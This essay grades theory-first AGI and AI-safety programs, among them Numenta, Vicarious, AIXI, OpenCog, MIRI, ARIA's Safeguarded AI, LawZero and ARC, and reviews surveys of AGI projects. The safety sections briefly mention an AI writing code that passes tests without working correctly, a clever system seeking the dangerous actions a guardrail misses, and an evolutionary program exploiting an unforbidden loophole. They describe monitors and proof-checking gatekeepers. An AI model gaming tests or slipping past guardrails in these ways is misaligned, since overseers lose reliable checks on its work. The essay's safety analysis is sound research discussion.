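HTM clearly beat the detectors in Numenta's original comparison. But ARIMA, which forecasts each value from a weighted sum of earlier values and earlier errors, did about as well without any theory of the brain. Their scores differ by 0.3 points, but they come from different papers, so the difference isn't meaningful. These results give little evidence that HTM's theory of the cortex gave it an advantage. Numenta also designed the benchmark, although it published the data and code so that others could check the results.

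More than a decade after Hawkins's book, the blogger, who was trying to build HTM systems independently, called the result the first example he had seen of HTM "doing something useful." Although HTM was a theory of the whole cortex, it offered no obvious first task, and he wondered what task an HTM system should perform and how anyone could measure it.

HTM counts as a narrow success. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) reports commercial use of Numenta's detector and discusses lessons from that use. Numenta later sold software that speeds up ordinary neural networks by leaving most of their units inactive, an idea it took from its work on the brain.

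#### The Thousand Brains Project

By then Hawkins had revised the theory. He now held that each cortical column, a small vertical unit of the neocortex, learns complete models of objects by following how its sensory input changes as the body moves. A fingertip moving over a mug feels only one small patch at a time, but a column that tracks where each patch lies can work out the mug's shape. In his account, thousands of columns do this at once, each with its own models, and perception results from a vote among them.

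*Thousand-Brains Systems* gives the first quantitative test of Monty, a program built on this account. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe how it recognises an object:

1. A simulated camera sees a small patch of the surface and passes its position, orientation and colour to a learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column.
2. The module lists the objects, positions and rotations that would fit.
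3. The camera moves, and each hypothesis gains or loses support depending on whether it predicted the next patch.
4. If a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, the module can send the camera to where the handle should be.
5. Several modules can compare hypotheses, which reduces the amount of movement they need.

The researchers trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations, and tested it on five new orientations. They reported that it compared favourably with vision transformers, a type of neural network used for images, on speed of learning, retention of old knowledge and use of computing power. Most of the transformers had already been trained on 14 million photographs.

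The comparison favors Monty. There were only 14 training images per object, every object stood alone on a black background, and the networks did not receive the artificially varied copies of images that engineers normally use in training. Giving Monty and the networks the same amount of data was fair because the researchers were asking which learns more from little data, but the answer matters less to a company that can collect a million images.

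In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent non-profit. The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor* reports seven full-time employees under Viviane Clay, with Hawkins as research adviser and board member. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) says the project aims in 2026 to build a larger community, a platform for other developers and new capabilities. Its design paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation". It is too early to grade the project, but more than twenty years after Hawkins published the first version of the theory, its work is still at the stage of recognising objects such as cups.

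Hawkins may be right about the cortex. HTM's sales and benchmark scores are not evidence either way, because a program can detect unusual values in a data stream without resembling a brain. His theory describes what a cortical column does more fully than how it does it, and each time his engineers had to invent the missing part.

### Vicarious

Dileep George left Numenta and founded Vicarious in California in 2010 with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. The two companies are therefore not independent cases, although George's technical approach soon became quite different from Hawkins's. Vicarious's stated goal was human-level AI, and its investors included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

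George theorised that the visual cortex uses a generative model, which can produce images as well as recognise them. Connections in the visual cortex run in both directions, so expectations can flow down while evidence flows up. The company's Recursive Cortical Network represented an object's outline separately from its surface, so it could recognise a letter whether it was black, striped or made of bricks. Small features combined into larger ones, and links between neighbouring features kept the outline continuous while allowing it to bend. To read an image, the network passed messages up and down this hierarchy until it found a set of letters that could have generated the image. It could then interpret two overlapping letters as one partly hidden behind the other.

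In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to try to keep out automated programs. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs* (George et al., 2017) gave the details in *Science*. The network solved about two thirds of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles, although a success rate of 1 percent is enough to make such a test useless. On a separate benchmark of text in photographs, it beat deep neural networks and needed about 300 times less training data.

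However, Google engineers had already reached 99.8 percent accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles with an ordinary deep network and millions of labelled examples, as Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reported in a 2013 paper on reading house numbers. George had correctly identified a weakness of such networks, their need for large amounts of data, and his model did need less. But data turned out to be easier to obtain than expected, and the general method could use more and more of it.

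Vicarious turned to robots for picking and packing goods, where a customer can't supply a million examples of every product. In 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, bought the business, reportedly for $100 million, and George and some of the researchers went to DeepMind. The grade is narrow success because the company had working robots and paying customers. Its visual model may well have been right for the kinds of image it handled, but Vicarious never showed how to extend it from letters and boxes to language or general reasoning.

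### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter began from a different question: what would the best possible agent do in a world about which it knew nothing in advance? He published his answer, AIXI, in 2000 and developed it in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The agent acts in cycles. In each one it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. In cycle $k$, AIXI chooses its action as follows:

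$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a computer program that might describe the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the listed observations ($o$) and rewards ($r$). A program that contradicts what the agent has already seen drops out.
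- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. This part comes from a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.
- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward from now until the last cycle, $m$.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
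- $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action that leads to the highest expected total.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience so far. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The other is 15 bits long and does the reverse. The shorter program has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight, so the expected reward is 32/33, or about 0.97, for the left button and about 0.03 for the right. If one press remains, AIXI presses left. If more remain, it still presses left first, and if it gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program and presses right.

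#### Why it cannot run, and what can

AIXI would have to consider every possible program. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. So no computer, however fast, can work out the exact sum. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each a limited running time. That version is computable but useless in practice, because the number of programs doubles with every bit of length. At 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ programs.

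Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that can run, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits. A technique from data compression averages over an enormous number of these trees, giving more weight to small ones, in time proportional only to the depth of the trees. The agent samples possible futures instead of considering all of them, and spends more effort on the promising ones.

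The same agent learned, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and to navigate several small mazes. It came close to the best possible score on most of these. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only part of the maze, it kept improving but did not reach optimal play.

This was an elegant demonstration, but the approximation lost AIXI's generality. AIXI can find any pattern that a program can express, while a suffix tree can find only patterns that depend on a limited stretch of recent history. The tree also has no natural way to represent objects or rules about them. A bigger computer allows deeper trees, but doesn't remove these limits.

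AIXI is the clearest example of a theory that gives no workable method, though even the theory has flaws. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the universal computer $U$, which determines which programs count as short. With an unlucky choice of $U$, the agent expects any departure from some fixed behaviour to end all future reward, and it may never test this. AIXI is therefore the best possible agent only relative to a given $U$, and the theory does not settle which $U$ to use.

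#### Where the researchers and the ideas went

The researchers who worked on AIXI were more successful than AIXI itself. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Veness and David Silver, who had worked together on the approximation, also joined DeepMind, where Silver led the work on AlphaZero. Hutter joined in 2019. Leike, another former student of Hutter's, later led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

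It is less clear how much of the theory they took with them. In 2007 Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed measuring it by average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature*, which Veness and Silver co-wrote, cites this work when it describes its aim. The paper used one learning algorithm to train a separate network for each of dozens of Atari games. But these were ordinary deep networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they did not use Solomonoff's sum over programs.

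Hutter also emphasized the link between prediction and compression. A program that gives the next symbol a probability $p$ can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. Since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, arguing that doing it well requires understanding the text.

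Language models seem to confirm this, since they are trained to predict text and became generally capable as their predictions improved. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, found that a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text compressed image fragments to 43 percent of their original size, compared with 59 percent for the standard PNG format. The 43 percent figure excludes the model itself, which is far larger than the images.

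This supports Hutter's view of prediction, but does not show that anyone built language models because of it. The mathematical connection goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, and engineers were training statistical models to predict words long before AIXI. The best-documented influence is Legg and Hutter's definition of the goal, so AIXI barely qualifies as "contributed part". Someone who counts only methods would give it no lasting result, and under either rating, an investor who backed AIXI in 2000 would have owned no part of DeepMind.

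### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel started OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project, building on software from his earlier company Novamente. His theory, cognitive synergy, starts from the fact that every known AI method gets stuck on some kinds of problem. Logical reasoning, for example, has too many possible inferences to consider, and evolutionary search spends time on hopeless candidates. If the methods share information, one can help when another gets stuck, and the combination may be intelligent even though no single method is.

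The shared store is the AtomSpace, a network in which items of knowledge are nodes and links. A link might state that cats are animals, together with numbers for how strongly this holds and how much evidence supports it. Several programs read and change the same network:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks draws uncertain conclusions from existing links.
- MOSES evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the ones that work best.
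- An attention system gives important items more "currency", so that the other programs know where to look.

When a virtual dog is learning to fetch, for example, MOSES tries out short programs for the dog's behaviour. The logic system infers that fetching resembles an earlier game, so MOSES can start from the program that worked there, and the attention system gives priority to memories of that game. With luck, MOSES has to search only a small fraction of the possibilities. But the parts can also hinder each other, because a bad conclusion from the logic system goes into the shared store, and everything else may build on it.

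Goertzel has forecast many times when AGI might arrive. In a 2006 talk he said that ten years might be enough to reach a positive technological singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human level, "if we really, really try". In early 2024 he considered human-level AGI plausible between 2027 and 2032. The later forecast covers AGI from any source and is still open. The earlier one was conditional, so he can say that the world did not try hard enough. OpenCog was indeed poorly funded for most of its life, depending on small grants, volunteers and contract work. But such a condition makes a forecast almost impossible to refute, much like Lenat's moving threshold for the number of facts Cyc needed.

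Funding came later from SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded to run a marketplace for AI services. It raised $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017 and became the main backer of his AGI research. By then the original OpenCog had controlled animated pets and helped run some of the conversations of Sophia, a humanoid robot. His associated ventures had also used MOSES to analyse genetic data. None of these applications demonstrated cognitive synergy, because no published comparison showed the combined system solving a broad range of problems that its parts could not solve alone.

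Goertzel and his colleagues decided that the old software was too slow and too awkward to extend, so they started over with a new version, Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a design with an AtomSpace that can spread over many computers and a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored as knowledge, so the system can inspect and rewrite them. The design also lets large neural networks work alongside the other methods. The developers released an early test version in 2024, and Hyperon has no grade yet.

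The original OpenCog falls under "no lasting result", although anyone who gives more weight to the genetic analyses could argue for a narrow success. Cognitive synergy is better described as untested than refuted. Different methods can plausibly help each other, and current AI systems often combine a language model with search, a calculator or a proof checker. But nobody has traced those combinations to OpenCog, and Goertzel's version left the hardest problem, how to make the methods help each other more often than they interfere, to later engineering. Hyperon's use of neural networks may make this easier, but it will also make any success harder to credit to the theory, since a capable language model connected to the AtomSpace could already do a great deal without cognitive synergy.

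## Programs that started from a theory of safe AI

Since 2000, a smaller group of researchers has started by asking what would make a very intelligent system safe. Their goals differed, so it would be unfair to judge them all by the same standard. Researchers who never set out to build such a system did not fail by not building one.

| Aim | Programs | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system that is safe by design | The early plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | No such system |
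| A mathematical theory for others to use | MIRI's later "agent foundations" research; the Alignment Research Center's theory work | No theory, or one that nobody can use in time |
| Tools for checking systems that others build | Safeguarded AI, a British government program | Tools that do not work or that nobody adopts |

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's history, its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. By 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this was wrong and that somebody would have to work out how to give such a machine good goals.

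MIRI itself still intended to build the AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly" AI that could improve itself. In MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, described a compromise with Yudkowsky over new bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would not need to build one, and acknowledged that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building AI first.

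People who knew MIRI still disagree about how bad the plan was. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, the researcher Wei Dai cites it as an example of poor strategy, because a small team with perhaps one philosopher planned to build an AI that would improve itself without limit. The author replies that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work, and MIRI had not built anything dangerous when that proved too hard.

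That is a good defence of the plan's safety, but it does not improve its grade. MIRI aimed to build general intelligence and never built a system, so the early plan falls under "no lasting result". The plan did help create a community of people who worry about advanced AI, but only products and methods count as lasting results here, which also excludes the engineers whom Japan's Fifth Generation project trained.

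#### Why the theory had to come first

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematics. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the reasoning with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can follow every line, but once programmers had this idea, they could say what a practical shortcut was supposed to approximate.

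Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. They claimed that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people, though they conceded that in many fields working technology had come before the theory. They also warned that people might build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them, which is roughly what happened.

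MIRI's agenda addressed problems that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, leaves out. AIXI observes its world from outside and has unlimited time to think, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about and must act before it has worked everything out. MIRI therefore studied how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, what makes a decision good, how to reason with limited time, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself.

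#### One problem: being unsure about mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "logical uncertainty" for being unsure what a system will do, even with a full description of it, because working out the answer would take too long. For example, someone with the blueprint of a complicated machine in a box may still not know whether a ball dropped into it will come out on the left or the right. This differs from being unsure because they don't know which machine is in the box. An agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software.

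Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That statement would then be a mathematical truth, which follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. The theory provides no guidance for a reasoner who has not yet calculated the digit.

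#### One result: logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offered a partial solution based on an imaginary stock market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
2. A slow theorem prover runs in the background and gradually settles which statements are true.
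3. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its workload does not explode as the days go by.
4. The reasoner passes the test if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a program prints a single number, and the reasoner prices "it prints 0" at 70 cents and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each and collect $1.30. At most one statement is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and makes at least 30 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with other programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A reasoner that passes the test must therefore learn to avoid the mistake, even for programs that nobody has run yet. Similarly, if there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the reasoner must come to price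 "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that passes the test. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders on limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined trades would earn almost nothing. They proved that any reasoner that passes has many good properties, several of which philosophers and mathematicians had wanted since 1950. For example, its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

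Logical induction was a real advance on a hard problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it has no way to prioritize useful questions, and many of its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. Unlike AIXI, it can run on a computer in principle, but it is about as far from being a usable machine as AIXI is.

#### From mathematics to secret engineering

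In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added a second line of research that involved much more programming. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, produces networks that nobody fully understands. MIRI hoped to find an alternative that would make the workings of capable AI transparent from the start.

Three years later, Nate Soares, by then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. Outsiders have little hope of identifying the cause if the executive director could not, especially as MIRI kept most of the work secret. The result is still useful for estimating a base rate because a well-motivated team tried to replace the dominant method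 with something easier to understand, and stopped without a product or a published method.

MIRI was small by the standards of the field, spending slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. An EA Forum topic page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, puts the total from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest listed funder, at over $14.7 million by July 2022, a fraction of what Cyc cost. Soares complained that the research was going too slowly for the time left. More money might have helped, but it is far from clear that it would have produced the missing ideas sooner.

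#### The end of the team

By January 2024, MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research, including its own, would progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It shifted its main focus to policy and public communication, and began campaigning for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that the team's kind of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both.

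Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found a grant. He set up a page for small donations and went back to "thinking about the most important things".

#### Was it worthwhile?

MIRI closed the team because it thought the research would take too long. In its announcement, MIRI called the research "stellar" and retracted none of it. One MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

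The researchers defended their work by claiming that progress in this area depends on finding better concepts, and that they were finding them. In MIRI's 2020 review, Demski described several of his papers as parts of an important shift in perspective. Scott Garrabrant had developed a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, was working on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. Kosoy said it opened the way to applying the mathematics of learning to many problems that had seemed out of reach.

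In the comments on *What just happened*, an early participant whose result underlies a well-known paper on cooperation between computer programs writes that agent foundations has little connection with the AI systems companies are now building. He calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and leaves others to decide whether it deserves money. Another commenter doubts that intelligence is simple enough to be explained by theories like those of physics. The essay's author replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin.

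The reply shows that a simple theory of intelligence may exist, but it gives little reason to expect that a dozen people would find one within ten years. (Researchers argued in 2025 about the wider question of whether mathematics-first research has a bad record in general.) Agent foundations half succeeded by its own standard. It produced theorems that other people could use, but nobody has shown that the builders of any capable system have used them, so it does not yet qualify as "contributed part".

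### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that others are unlikely to pay for. Its Safeguarded AI program started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple proposed putting a gatekeeper between powerful AI and anything it could damage, such as a power grid, rather than building a general intelligence.

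The gatekeeper has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the grid behaves, including what is uncertain. (AI researchers also use "world model" for something a neural network learns from data. Here it is an explicit description that people can read and correct.)
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the AI's plan add no more than a tiny amount to the risk of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
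- A proof checker examines the AI's evidence that its plan meets the specification in the world model. If the evidence fails, the plan does not run.

This arrangement takes advantage of proofs often being much easier to check than to find. Suppose the voltage on a line must stay within 3 volts of its target and starts within 2. Each second, the AI's controller halves the error, and then disturbances add at most 1 volt. Nobody can test every possible sequence of disturbances. But if the error is at most 2 volts now, it will be at most 2 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2 volts a second later, and so on for every second after that, so the voltage never leaves the safe range. The AI may have to search hard for a boundary like the 2 volts here, but a small, trusted program can check it with one line of arithmetic.

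The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a storm causes disturbances of 2 volts, larger than the model allows for, the error can grow from 2 volts to 3 and then to 3.5. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes the grid. Engineers can measure the disturbances to a line voltage and leave a margin, but nobody knows how to write a comparable model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect.

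#### Overtaken by ordinary models

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, mainly to train specialised AI that could use these tools. It abandoned this part of the program in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without his help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping this part of the program immediately.

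The original argument for a gatekeeper had also weakened. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan made most sense if companies might hold back their most dangerous models, but ARIA later wrote that the pace of progress had falsified this hypothesis. ARIA cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work towards cybersecurity.

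Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She observes that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can check it, so ARIA is paying for open-source tools that let large numbers of agents write software and prove it correct. The £18 million went into these tools. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the program aims instead to make society more resilient.

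There is good evidence that verified software can be secure. In an earlier American military program called HACMS, expert attackers failed to break formally verified components, some on a helicopter that carried people. The work of proving programs correct grew too fast as they became larger, but AI agents may be able to do most of it. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power and water systems as a first demonstration. A proof is also harder to cheat than a set of tests because it has to cover every case, whereas an AI can write code that passes the tests and does nothing else right.

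People still have to decide what the software should do. If a firewall's specification leaves out a way to attack it, a flawless proof will not help. Ammann accepts that people still need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of the program studies how people can review them.

Safeguarded AI has no grade yet because it runs until the end of 2027. It is not a theory-first attempt at general intelligence under the three-question test, because its leaders never planned to build one and changed course when measurements contradicted their expectations. They dropped the part that competed with general-purpose models and kept the part that becomes more useful as those models improve. The remaining goal is much more modest, since a verified firewall would be valuable but would not show that the AI that wrote it is safe.

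### Scientist AI and LawZero

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and colleagues argued that the danger comes from building agents, systems that pursue goals in the world. They proposed a new kind of capable system, a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it, with about $30 million in donations.

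One proposed use is as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to take an action, and two theories fit the data. One has a 90 percent probability and implies a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. The other has a 10 percent probability and implies a 30 percent chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it.

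In 2024 Bengio and colleagues had proved that a more cautious version of this rule, which uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, can put an upper bound on the true risk. The proof requires the correct theory to be among those the system considers, a strong assumption about the real world that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid. Computing the exact probabilities for all possible theories is also infeasible, as it was for AIXI, so Bengio's approach is to train neural networks to approximate them. This makes the project closer to current methods than it may sound, and probably more feasible, but the proof does not automatically apply to the approximation.

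Anyone could turn even a perfect Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Companies have good commercial reasons to do that. LawZero is too young to grade, and its founders' results so far are mostly mathematical. It aims to produce a highly capable system, so failing to produce one would count against it, whereas the lack of one does not count against agent foundations.

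### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training language models on human ratings, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its theory team accepts that companies will keep training neural networks by gradient descent, and looks for a mathematical way to explain what a trained network will do.

To be 95 percent confident that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million, you need about three million random tests without a failure. ARC wants to estimate such small probabilities from the network's connections instead. A strict proof is usually impossible, so in a 2022 paper Christiano and two colleagues proposed arguments that work more like a mathematician's educated guess. In such an argument, you assume that two events are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

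For example, suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a thousand. The first estimate is one in a million. If someone then notices that both signals respond to the same word, the estimate rises, perhaps to nearly one in a thousand. Unlike a proof, the argument can change when new facts come in. The 2022 paper left open the hard problem of finding a general procedure for making such estimates and noticing the connections that matter.

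The results since then have been modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating how often small language models produce a rare word. All of them beat random testing, but the methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the word did better than the one that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. In early 2026 ARC published a collection of small networks as a challenge to other researchers, because many of the networks still had no full explanation. Each had fewer than 1,500 parameters, about a millionth as many as GPT-2, which was itself considered small by then.

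ARC's more practical work has had more influence than its theory work, which remains unfinished. ARC's model-testing team became METR, and Dalrymple changed Safeguarded AI partly because of METR's measurements. Christiano left ARC in 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

### What a safety guarantee adds to the difficulty

These programs share some problems with the older ones. MIRI's secrecy, like Cycorp's, left outsiders unable to judge what had worked. General learning methods also improved so quickly that MIRI ran out of time and ARIA no longer needed its specialised AI. Google's large networks had overtaken Vicarious in much the same way.

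Safety also makes the technical task harder. A chatbot that answers 99 percent of questions correctly is a good product, but a guardrail that stops 99 percent of dangerous actions lets through 10,000 of every million, and a clever system may look for the ones it misses. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to forbid.

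Builders of capable systems can also learn from failures that do little damage. Safety researchers can do this with small models and minor mistakes, but not with the disaster they most want to prevent. And other people set their deadline. If Hawkins is proved right about the cortex only in 2040, the delay won't make Numenta's theory any less correct. But a theory of how to build the first general intelligence safely loses most of its value if somebody has already built one another way.

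Unlike Cyc and OpenCog, a safety program can let others build the capable system and supply only the means of checking it. Faster progress in AI may then help, as ARIA hopes. A program that builds its own system has to make it both capable and safe, so its chance of success cannot be higher than its chance of building a capable one.

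## Surveys of AGI projects and what became of them

Famous cases such as Cyc, the Human Brain Project and MIRI cannot show how often similar programs succeed. A list compiled before the outcome was clear is better evidence, because the compiler could not choose projects based on how they ended.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published two surveys of AGI projects. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to identify every active AGI project, and Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider search. They wanted to inform policy, so they recorded where each project was, who ran it and how seriously its developers took safety, but did not judge whether its design would work.

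### How the surveys found projects

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the 2017 search covered eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and keyword searches. It found 45 projects in 30 countries. The 2020 search added Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers. It found 72 active projects in 37 countries, 39 of them not on the first list. The new sources supplied 26 of those 39, and 24 of the 39 had already been active in 2017, so most of the apparent growth came from a more thorough search.

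Fitzgerald and colleagues counted projects working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and they included brain simulations. They counted deep learning projects, which train neural networks with many layers, only if the builders said they were aiming at AGI, because there were too many to review individually. They left out MIRI because it worked on safety and was not building an AGI. They also excluded 39 ventures that advertised AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

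Fifty-three of the 72 projects fell into the two smallest size classes, roughly 15 full-time people or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. A success rate for the whole list would therefore mainly describe hobbyists and very small companies. One of these companies, Kimera in Oregon, announced in 2016 that it had "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology", which others described as a personal assistant like Siri. Another, ORBAI, started in 2018 and intended to reach AGI by 2025.

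Academics made optimistic forecasts too. Pei Wang of Temple University leads NARS, a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and time. In 2011 he suggested that it might reach human level by 2021. That date and ORBAI's have both passed, and the general systems of 2026 came from other laboratories. In his online overview *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), Wang acknowledges that the ambitious early projects to build a thinking machine all failed to reach their goal.

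Both surveys relied on public information, and the 2020 team searched mainly in English. Six of the projects that team found were already active in 2017 but had no public presence then. The figure of 72 is therefore a minimum, and it probably omits more projects in China and Russia than in the United States.

### How many projects disappeared

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017, of which 57 were still active. The other 13, about 19 percent, had become inactive within three years. If the same share survived each year, the yearly survival rate was the cube root of 57/70, or 0.934, and about 6.6 percent of projects became inactive each year. At that rate, half of the projects would be inactive after about ten years.

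The true loss was probably higher, because the researchers added 25 of the 70 projects in hindsight. Of the 45 on the original list, 12 had become inactive by 2020, a loss of 27 percent, or about 9.8 percent a year. Only one of the 25 later additions had become inactive by then. At the original group's rate, about seven would have.

Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that pages on Crunchbase and GitHub usually stay online after a project stops, which should limit this bias. The later additions were also a different kind of project, mostly small private companies. But the gap is large, most likely because a search in 2020 found active projects more easily than defunct ones. The original list is the better guide because Baum compiled it before anyone could know which projects would last.

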